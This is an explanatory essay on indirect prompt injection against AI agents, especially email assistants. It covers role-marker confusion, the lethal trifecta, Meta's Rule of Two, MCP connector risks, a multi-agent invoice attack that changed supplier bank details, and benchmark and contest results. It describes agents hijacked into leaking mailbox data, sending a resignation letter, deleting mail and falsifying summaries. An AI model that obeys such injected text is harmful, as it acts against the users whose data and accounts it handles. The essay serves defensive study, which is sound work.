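# Which AI assistants and agents are unsafe to build while prompt injection is unsolved

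## How prompt injection works, and why an assistant that reads email is exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker writes text that the model processes along with its other input, and the model then acts for the attacker instead of the user. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the name in 2022. The risk was mostly low then, because most models only produced text for someone to read. It grew when developers began connecting models to mailboxes, browsers and company databases.

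Developers call a model connected in this way an agent. It runs in a loop and can call tools that, for example, read mail or send messages to carry out a request. An assistant that reads and answers email, the running example here, is about the simplest agent that people want.

### One request, step by step

When a user types "summarise my unread mail", the agent's software puts the request into a longer text called the prompt. The prompt opens with the developer's instructions, which cover what the assistant is for, how it should behave, which tools it has and how to write a request for each. The user's words come after that. The model then continues the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

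The prompt contains no mail yet, so a well-trained model produces a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software then executes, rather than a summary. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) describes an early prototype by the developer Justin Alvey that shows this process clearly. Alvey's prompt included a few sample exchanges showing a short command for fetching mail, with options for how recent the messages should be and whether they were unread or important. The model learned from those samples when to write the command.

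The software runs the command, fetches (say) twelve emails, adds their text to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may then output the summary, which ends the loop, or another tool call to open an attachment, look up an address or send a reply. The software executes that call as it did the first, and it cannot determine which words in the prompt caused it.

If an assistant reads twelve emails, eleven might come from colleagues and shops, and the twelfth from a stranger who has written it as a request to the assistant. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Developers train models to follow instructions in that sequence, which is most of what makes them useful. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, the stranger controls its next tool call.

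### Why the labels do not hold

Current models use special markers to divide the stream of tokens into roles, such as the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools. The model should give the developer's text priority over the user's, and treat tool output, which includes emails, as information rather than instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens in the stream. An operating system can refuse to open a file regardless of how the request is worded, whereas a role marker constrains the model only as much as training has taught it to.

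Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure that force. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only what the markers do inside the model. They then applied it to a short gardening conversation with gpt-oss-20b. The classifier assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, which should have caused the classifier to label all of it as user text.

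The same thing happened with the roles that matter for email. When Ye and colleagues put text written in a user's manner inside the markers for tool output, a classifier reading one model's internal activity scored the text as 88% user and 9% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The classifier is an indirect measure and the last result is a correlation, but these findings make it hard to treat the markers as a security boundary.

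Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a model might resist an attack in an email. A model that registered the email as outside content should resist however the attacker phrases the next one, but a model that resisted because the email resembled attacks from its training may fail against a new phrasing. Both produce the same good score on a fixed test, so you can't tell from a developer's report of such a score which reason applies. Ye and colleagues think current defences depend largely on resemblance to attacks from training.

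*ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An ordinary model gives a word the same embedding whether it appears in the user's request or in a stranger's email. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data, so data tokens differ from instruction tokens from the start. In tests, models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. This improves on a marker at the edge of a passage and helps the model ignore injected instructions, but the model can still follow them.

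### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types SQL into the surname box can get the database to run it. The fault looks the same in the email assistant, where trusted instructions and a stranger's text also end up in one string.

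Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with blanks in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command without using the visitor's text, then treats that text only as a value to store or look up, so nothing the visitor types can change the command.

Language models have no equivalent fix. David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's advisory body on computer security, argued this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can scan for attacks, train the model to put its instructions first, or mark which passages are data, but David C counts all of these as attempts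 to add a distinction to a technology that does not have it. David C's concern is that security staff who trained on websites tend to assume that prompt injection is the same problem and can be fixed in the same way.

An email assistant has to understand the emails it reads, whereas a database never has to understand the surnames it stores. "Please send me the slides by Friday" is phrased as an instruction. A decent summary has to convey it as one, and the user may well want the assistant to find the slides and send them. Text that the model could not interpret would be safe, but the assistant could not summarize it or act on it.

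David C prefers another comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer should ask how much harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the email assistant, that means assuming that anyone who can write to the mailbox can also search it and send from it. This seems the right way to work out the worst case, even for a model that resists nearly every attack.

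### Who attacks, and what they can do

In this scenario, the user and the developer are both honest. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party who is "not the user nor the AI". The attacker needs only the victim's email address to reach an email assistant, not a password or malicious software on the victim's computer. If the assistant processes unread mail by itself, the victim doesn't have to open the message for the attack to work. Opening it may not help the victim notice the attack either, because the attacker can write the malicious instructions in white text on a white background, which the model can still read.

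People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. A jailbreaker tries to get a chatbot to break its maker's rules, for instance by giving out a recipe for a weapon. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else, when it threatens their own customers. The terms also overlap. Researchers call an attack direct prompt injection when the attacker addresses the model personally, and this includes some jailbreaks, such as a user's message that imitates the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are inside content that the model processes for someone else. This is the kind that endangers a person with an email assistant, and it is what "prompt injection" means from here on unless otherwise specified.

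*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave indirect prompt injection its name. Greshake and colleagues had built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, before comparable commercial products came out, with tools to search the web, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes. In one demonstration, the assistant received an email containing an injected prompt, consulted the address book and forwarded the prompt to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it. In another, the injected text made the assistant save it in its notes, and it took effect again in a later session. The mailbox was simulated and all the content was prepared, so these demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. But Greshake and colleagues also tried hidden text on Bing Chat, a live Microsoft product, and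 the text changed how it behaved.

Two months later, Willison looked at Alvey's prototype, which could by then search a real mailbox and send replies that its owner dictated. He asked what would happen if somebody emailed it a command, and pointed out that, by default, nothing would stop the assistant from obeying.

Attackers have various aims, the most obvious of which is stealing data. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains invisible instructions to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. An attacker can also steal data without having the agent send email. In 2023 Willison got ChatGPT to put the contents of a database into a web address and present it as a link. Clicking the link would have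 sent the data to the site's owner. Roman Samoilenko had already found that an image could also send out data, because displaying it means requesting it from a web address, which can contain the data.

An attacker may prefer to act in the user's name. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's automated attacker found in Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email while working on the task and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

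A hostile email can also damage the user's information. Willison's imagined email contained instructions to forward some messages, then delete them and the email itself, which would leave the user little to find. Greshake and colleagues listed less noticeable attacks, including falsely summarising another sender's email and hiding a message altogether. Misreporting, unlike the other harms, requires no tools. A hostile email can corrupt a summary even when the assistant can only summarise, and a user who reads summaries instead of the originals would find it hard to notice.

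An assistant that reads email is exposed to prompt injection because any stranger can put text into the mailbox. The mailbox also holds private data, such as contracts, medical letters and password reset messages, and the assistant can usually send email. Willison calls this combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta".

### In what sense the problem is unsolved

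Prompt injection remains unsolved even though some defenses work and models have become much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that one model failed on only 0.05% of the direct injections from the company's automated attacker. In July 2026, the trade publication The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* after Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with its extra safeguards switched on.

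No current defence guarantees that a prompt injection will fail. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Parameterised queries provide such a guarantee against SQL injection, which fails every time for a reason known in advance. OpenAI was promoting a browser agent at the time and had reason to claim more if it could, which makes its admission more credible. Anthropic likewise called the problem "far from" solved when it presented Claude Opus 4.5, then its most resistant model, and said that an attack success rate of 1% still represented meaningful risk.

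A 1% failure rate matters here, even though ordinary software fails more often than that, because attackers deliberately look for the weak spot. Willison pointed out in 2023 that if a filter stops 95% of attacks, someone who is trying will find the other 5% and probably share it. An attacker can send a thousand variants of an email, or the same email to a thousand people.

OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observes that the most effective attacks now look less like commands and more like the plausible office correspondence a con artist would send. Filters for hostile text usually miss these attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's answer is to limit what the agent can do, much as a firm caps the refunds a customer service employee can issue because customers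 will sometimes fool that employee. The company also expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist manipulation better than a person does.

The comparison with human employees is the best argument for optimism, and it has some merit. People also lack a hard boundary between instruction and data, yet firms let them read email. But the comparison supports capping the refunds an employee can issue at least as strongly as it supports trusting the employee. It also leaves out that many users run the same model, so an attack that works on one copy has a fair chance of working on the others.

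Government agencies have drawn stricter conclusions. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives phishing emails aimed at email-monitoring agents as its example of a weakness that agents inherit from language models. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and reading a working mailbox would rarely qualify. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. The NCSC's most recent advice, from August 2026, tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or an agent framework, since attackers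 can get past them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

Despite their difference in tone, OpenAI and the NCSC both expect some attacks to succeed, and both want limits outside the model on what a hijacked agent can do. They differ over what to do when those limits still leave too much exposed. OpenAI sells the agent, keeps hardening it and advises users to be careful. The NCSC's David C says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for ...".

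## Which combinations of capabilities make a design unsafe

Like the NCSC's David C, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, tells operators to plan for the worst case, in which the model follows any malicious instruction that reaches it. The only limit on the harm is then what the agent can read and do. For example, an agent can't leak a file it can't open, and it can't pay an invoice without a payment tool.

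Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured this limit on the banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instruction in the data an agent reads while doing a simulated job. Alhindi replaced the model with a script that attempted every tool call the attacker's goal required, so the results don't depend on a model's ability to resist the attack. The script reached the attacker's goal in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available, and in 67 when it had only the functions the user's task needed. The second result is close to the best a designer could achieve by restricting functions, because Alhindi took the list of needed functions from the benchmark's own solutions. A designer who has to grant permissions before knowing the task would grant more.

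### What data theft requires

An agent can be used to steal data when it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally. To steal a contract from a user's mailbox, for example, a stranger needs to get instructions to the model, and the agent needs to be able to read the contract and send it somewhere the stranger can read it. A designer who removes any one of the three prevents the theft, whatever the stranger writes.

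An assistant that read only mail the user had written, with quoted replies stripped out, could search and send freely because no stranger's text would reach it. An assistant attached to a new, empty mailbox might obey a stranger's email but would have nothing to send back. An assistant that could read everything but only display plain text on the user's screen might well find the contract on the stranger's orders, but it would show it only to the user, who already has it.

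It is hard to block every way a tool could send data out. Willison calls the possibilities "almost limitless", since any web request will do. Vendors still usually choose this fix. By June 2025, Willison had collected a long list of vulnerable products, and their makers had promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the way data got out. This makes commercial sense because customers buy an email assistant to read private mail that other people send them, and few care whether it can load images.

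### Harm that leaks nothing

An attacker can also do damage without stealing data. A hijacked email assistant could delete a week of mail, pay a false invoice or tell a colleague that a meeting is off. When OpenAI's automated attacker got Atlas to send a resignation letter, the harm came from sending it, since the letter contained no secret. An agent needs only exposure to untrusted content and a delete tool to be tricked into deleting mail, so a designer who checked only for the trifecta would miss that risk. Willison (2025) conceded in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft and that agents with tools face "even nastier" risks.

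Much of this damage is hard to undo. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists deleting files, merging code, changing access policies, making payments, publishing content and triggering physical movement.

Removing tools that an agent doesn't need reduces such damage but doesn't eliminate it, because the attacker may want the same action as the user, but on a different target. When Alhindi ran the AgentDojo tasks with a real model, restricting the agent to the functions its task needed cut successful attacks from 48% of attempts to 7%. Every attack that still succeeded used only those functions. In about half of them, the agent had the payment function to pay a bill and used it to pay the attacker. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that any harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination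 or trigger a capability that the agent did not have. The payments to the attacker fit neither description, unless the designer grants permissions as narrow as "pay this supplier".

### Meta's Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta, the company behind Facebook, published a rule that covers both theft and destructive actions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

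- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means one context window, the text that the model works from. Meta's position is that an agent should not work autonomously if a request needs all three properties and the agent can't start a fresh session partway through. In that case, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find "another reliable means of validation".

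Meta widened two of Willison's parts. It changed private data to "sensitive systems or private data", which includes a company's production settings, for example. It also changed external communication to external communication or any change of state, such as deleting mail or paying an invoice.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam email containing instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. To follow the rule, the developer could let Email-Bot read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, or run it somewhere without sensitive data, such as a test environment. The developer could also let it read everything but send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

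Most of these measures limit a property without removing it entirely. The safeguards on Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, which searches the web and has access to the user's details, do the same. The assistant may open only web addresses that a trusted source returned, because an address it composed itself could contain the user's data. A person also confirms each booking.

A commentary on the security blog mbgsec, which borrows Meta's title, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), welcomes this narrowing but finds a "BIG problem" in the email example. The developer would have to separate untrusted spam from sensitive private emails, and both arrive in the same inbox. This objection seems right for an email assistant, and it removes most of the choice the rule appears to offer. Connecting the mailbox brings in both untrusted input and private data, so the developer can easily restrict only the power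 to act. The alternative is to filter by sender, which fails when an attacker takes over a friend's account.

Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. It could start by browsing the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access at the moment it loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because text from the web pages remains in the context, so an agent that read internal documents and then regained web access would have all three properties at once.

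### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive property covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. He said an agent without this property can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter". Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

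Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes it less useful as a test. To decide whether an agent has sensitive access, the designer must now judge whether damage to a given system would matter, which is much of what the designer hoped the rule would settle. Email sent in the user's name is an easy case even if it contains no secrets, because the user's reputation matters. An account on a public forum is harder. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society with the same ambiguity. It contained no private data, but every agent read what the others said, and some of the tools allowed crimes and changed the state of the simulated world.

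The rule also allows designs in which an injection can corrupt a summary, even if the agent can't take actions. Meta lists misinformation among the "lower consequence" outcomes, which is fair for a garbled newsletter but seems less fair for a summary that gives the wrong account number for an invoice, because the user may then make the payment that the agent couldn't. Human approval has the same weakness because, as Meta warns, a user may blindly confirm whatever the screen shows.

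Agents that never read a stranger's text can still do harm by mistake, and Meta places such errors outside the rule. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), a report from the security vendor Adversa AI, mentions a coding agent that, with no attacker involved, deleted a production database despite an explicit order to freeze changes.

### Nine designs by capability

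The table shows what nine kinds of application can do as developers usually build them. It splits Meta's last property into two columns, one for whether the application can send data out and one for whether it can change things, because these abilities call for different restrictions.

| Design | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | External communication | Changes of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
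| Inbox summariser | Yes: mail from anyone | Yes: the mailbox | No, if it displays plain text without images or links | No |
| Assistant that reads and replies | Yes: mail from anyone | Yes: mailbox and contacts | Yes: email | Yes: sends in the user's name, may file or delete |
| Office assistant over mail and files | Yes: mail, shared documents, chats | Yes: whatever the employee can open | Usually: messages, links, images | Often: edits documents and calendars |
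| Browser agent on logged-in accounts | Yes: every page it visits | Yes: whatever the accounts show | Yes: page requests and forms | Yes: purchases, posts, settings |
| Coding agent with credentials | Yes: outside code, bug reports, web pages | Yes: source code, keys, sometimes live systems | Yes: network access, code uploads | Yes: runs commands, changes code |
| Customer-service agent reading tickets | Yes: customers' messages | Yes: customer records | Yes: replies to the customer | Often: refunds, password resets, record changes |
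| Personal agent with many connected accounts | Yes: through most accounts | Yes: across all of them | Yes: several routes | Yes: several kinds |
| CV screener | Yes: applicants' CVs | Yes: applicants' details | No, if only the recruiter sees the result | Only if software acts on the score |
| Web researcher without private data | Yes: web pages | No, apart from the user's question | Yes: web requests | Little: may submit forms |

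Every row includes untrusted content, since all these applications are built to read other people's text. The rows therefore differ mainly in what a hijacked agent could reach. The customer-service agent has an unusually direct way to send data out, because its job is to reply to whoever sent the ticket, who may be the attacker. The CV screener fits the scheme least well. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV wants a better score, and the screener needs no further capability to give one.

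A "no" in the table means that the agent lacks a capability, and is not a measure of how well the model resists attack. Neelou and colleagues make the same point about the classes of agent they rate as lower risk. Those classes score well because they lack part of the trifecta, and adding that part would change their rating.

### How a design acquires the missing part

The simplest way to make a design unsafe is to add a connector. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users plug in programs, called MCP servers, from different suppliers. A server might offer access to a calendar, a database or a web search. Willison complains that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers, and that no supplier can protect them from the resulting combination. A vendor can block the ways data could leave through its own product, but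 it can't block those opened by another tool the customer installs.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found that 370 of them, or 27.2%, had at least one tool an attacker could use. Tools that take in outside content appeared on 121 servers, tools that reach private data on 149, and tools with network access on 89. Each group makes up less than 11% of the total, so most servers would look harmless to a security team that inspected them one at a time. But a user who installs one server from each group gives their agent all three capabilities of the trifecta.

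*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager whose agent connects to email, customer support, two project trackers and the company's data warehouse. A customer can write a support ticket but cannot access the warehouse. The agent can access both, so a malicious customer can write a ticket that instructs it to fetch data from the warehouse and send it outside the company. Monitoring may miss this because agents routinely read files and send emails. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft.

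Private data can also spread between tools without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 controlled tasks and found that credentials crossed trust boundaries while the models did what the user had asked. For example, an agent that moves a project to another directory may copy the production passwords too. Any agent with access to only the new directory can then read passwords that nobody decided to give it.

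An agent's memory can carry an attack between sessions that each appear to comply with Meta's rule. Suppose an assistant browses the web on Monday, without access to private data, and saves notes. On Tuesday it opens the user's files and sends email, and reads no new outside content, only its notes. Each session appears to have only two of the rule's properties, yet a stranger's text that the assistant read on Monday can steer Tuesday's email. The mbgsec commentary raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state, and suggests this will be crucial for agents that keep a persistent scratch pad. Even if saving notes counts as a change of state, Monday's session still complies, because its only other property is untrusted input. The designer also has to treat the notes as untrusted on Tuesday, because their contents came from the web.

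Shared memory can give an agent private data as well as hostile text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves one user's private budget in one session and includes it in an answer to a different user in the next. A designer who had given the agent no access to private files in the second session would have wrongly judged it safe from data theft.

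Adding a second agent can have the same effect. Alhindi tested a case close to the email assistant, in which a team of five agents handles a small firm's invoices. An email agent reads suppliers' messages and has no other tools. An invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's records. A coordinator assigns the work and keeps the bank's list of payees. A fourth agent approves payments, and a fifth makes them. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two by itself.

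Alhindi then applied the rule to the whole team by drawing a graph with an arrow from one agent to another wherever text can pass between them. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent along the arrows, and that agent can call a function that changes state or sends something out. Four of the five agents met this condition. Text from an email could pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. It could also reach the approval and payment agents through a ledger that worked as a shared memory, since the invoice agent writes notes in it and the others read them.

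To test whether the running system behaved as the graph predicted, Alhindi sent it a genuine-looking invoice from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. A note addressed to AI assistants asked for a change to the supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test because each invoice was approved with the old account before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

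Alhindi repaired the team by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program, which extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each message and discards the rest. In 40 further runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The rates come from one team, one hostile email and GPT-4o mini, which is a weak model by late 2026, so a current model might pass the note on less often. But the path from the inbox to the list of payees exists whichever model the team uses. The repair works because paying an invoice needs only a few fixed fields. It would not work for an assistant that summarises customers' complaints, because that assistant needs the customers' own words.

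Designs also change after approval. Neelou and colleagues describe automated company workflows that grow through small edits over months, such as an added connector or exception, until nobody understands what the whole workflow can do. A check made at launch is weak evidence that such a system is safe a year later.

### Whether useful agents can do without all three parts

One could object that these rules condemn nearly everything worth building. The security technologist Bruce Schneier came close to saying so in September 2025, when he quoted the parts of the trifecta in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* and remarked that they are "basically the point of AI agents".

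In an Adversa AI report, Neelou and colleagues rated 100 commercial and publicly available agents in June 2026 and found the trifecta in 98% of them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) called the assessment independent, but Adversa AI is a vendor. Neelou and colleagues chose the agents to represent the market, not at random. They define the last part of the trifecta as outbound action in one place and as the ability to execute tools in another. An agent that runs code in a sealed environment would meet the second definition even though it can't send anything out. They also attribute the low risk scores of some customer-facing bots and read-only analytics tools to a missing part of the trifecta, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only two of the 100 agents lacked one.

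Adversa AI's announcement stretched the result further, saying that the 98% "ship critically vulnerable out of the box". A successful injection could lead to theft in an agent with this combination, but how often injections succeed depends on the model and the defences around it, which a list of capabilities doesn't include.

The combination would still be normal if the figure were lower, as the objection says. That makes the advice to avoid it harder to follow, but it doesn't make the combination any safer. The objection also doesn't account for the difference between what a product can do and what a particular request needs. An agent doesn't need to be able to send email to summarise the morning's mail, or have access to the user's bank to compare hotels. OpenAI's Atlas has a logged-out mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials, and Willison, who is otherwise sceptical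 of browser agents, called it "very smart". For coding agents that run unattended, Willison (2026) endorsed advice to put them in a container or virtual machine, restrict their network access and keep passwords and keys away from them. A coding agent can still write and test code under those restrictions.

The objection is strongest when a single request needs all the capabilities at once, such as asking an assistant to go through the inbox overnight and answer whatever needs an answer. Meta concedes that some "highly sought-after use cases" will not fit its rule, such as a background process in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. For these, it hopes for further research on automated overseers that would approve actions in a person's place. If such an overseer is a language model that reads the same emails, an attacker can try to inject it too.

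## What controlled tests show about defences against prompt injection

A developer who wants all three capabilities in one agent has to stop injections some other way. Researchers have proposed many defences and usually test them in simulations, where a successful attack harms nobody and software can check exactly what the agent did.

### How a test works

Many of these tests build on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Alhindi used to measure the effect of removing tools. *AgentDojo* simulates four environments: an office with email, a calendar and cloud files; a bank; a travel agency; and a company's workspace on the chat service Slack. Each has made-up data and working tools for reading and changing it.

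A test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The user might ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to email a security code to an outside address. The attacker's text goes somewhere the agent will read during the task, such as the body of an email. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired each task with every goal from the same environment, which gave 629 cases.

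After each run, ordinary software checks what changed in the simulated mailbox, accounts and calendar. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to having a language model grade the run, since an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader. The software reports how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and the attack success rate, which here means the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

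A low attack success rate means little without the usefulness scores, because an agent that refused to open any mail would score 0%. A low rate can also reflect incompetence. Among the models of 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often tried the attacker's task and failed. By June 2026 AgentDojo had grown to more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It also includes runs in which the user openly asks for the attacker's goal, to test whether the agent can achieve it.

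Attack success rates in individual cases can differ greatly from the average. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. Attacks never achieved one goal in the travel environment, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal details. The agent often did only one of the two.

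### Where defences intervene

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around everything a tool returns and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. Several defences in the 2024 tests increased the number of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, presumably by keeping it focused on the original request.

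Developers can also train the model on data that contains injected instructions, rewarding it for answering the user instead of following them. The example that researchers test most often is Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

A filter is a separate program that reads each tool result before the agent does. PIGuard, ProtectAI and PromptGuard are small classifiers trained to recognise injections. DataFilter is a language model that removes any injected instruction and returns the rest of the text.

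Other defences limit what the agent can do, whatever text it reads. With the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside content, and the software withholds the rest. Progent uses a language model to derive a policy from the user's request and update it during the task. Ordinary code blocks any tool call the policy doesn't allow. DRIFT plans the steps in advance and has a language model judge any departure from the plan.

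In the 2024 tests, the tool filter cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5% and a classifier cut it to 8%. The classifier also raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. The tool filter worked because many users' tasks only required the agent to read something, while the attack required it to send something. In 17% of cases, the user's task needed every tool that the attack needed, so the filter could not help. Debenedetti and colleagues also pointed out that if the user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a task that comes with the right tools. Their tests didn't cover this.

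### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All these early results came from fixed attacks, which the researchers wrote once and used against every model and defence. The success rate of a fixed attack depends heavily on its wording. When the standard AgentDojo injection addressed the wrong user or the wrong model by name, its success rate fell from about 46% to about 23%. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack, and they intended others to add adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to get past the defence in place.

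In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the best new one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, though they weren't designed for them.

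A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by repeating the same attack. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts, which for an email assistant means sending 25 emails.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) built a simple defence that cleans what goes into each tool and what comes out. It achieved perfect security on the fixed tests in AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks. They took this mostly as evidence against the benchmarks, in which they found flawed measures of success, software bugs and weak attacks.

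### A contest against an email assistant

The best test of adaptive attacks on email is a public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which offered cash prizes for attacking a simulated assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, of which 208,095 were distinct texts. Each attempt was an email to the assistant's user, and it succeeded if the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address without the user asking it to.

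The contest had four levels. In the first, the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, and in the second, a summary of the ten latest. In the third, the user asked a question about a project and the software fetched the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker's email had to look relevant too. The fourth was similar, but the attack also had to make the assistant find a confidential profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker.

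The organisers tested two models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, with four defences: spotlighting, a commercial text classifier from Microsoft, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed its task. Some levels combined all four. Contestants knew which defence they faced and how it worked, but couldn't see what the assistant wrote.

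Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded completely. Of about 371,000 emails, 180,000 reached the model undetected, 7,200 of those got it to call the email tool, and about 3,000 produced the right message to the right address. But contestants could keep trying, so the share of teams that eventually succeeded is more relevant to the risk from a motivated attacker. On the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge, while 17% beat all the defences combined.

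The defences still made attacks harder. Teams that beat the text classifier needed 89 attempts on average, and those that beat the judge needed 506, though the numbers varied enormously. Evading detection also seemed to weaken an attack. The assistant called the email tool for 19% of the emails that a filter caught, but for only 4% of those that got past. Forceful instructions to the model are persuasive but easy to detect, and toning them down makes them less persuasive.

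Text classifiers did worst because many of the successful emails read like ordinary office mail. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran the defences on every email that had triggered the tool, two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68% of the first-phase emails, while the judge caught 99%.

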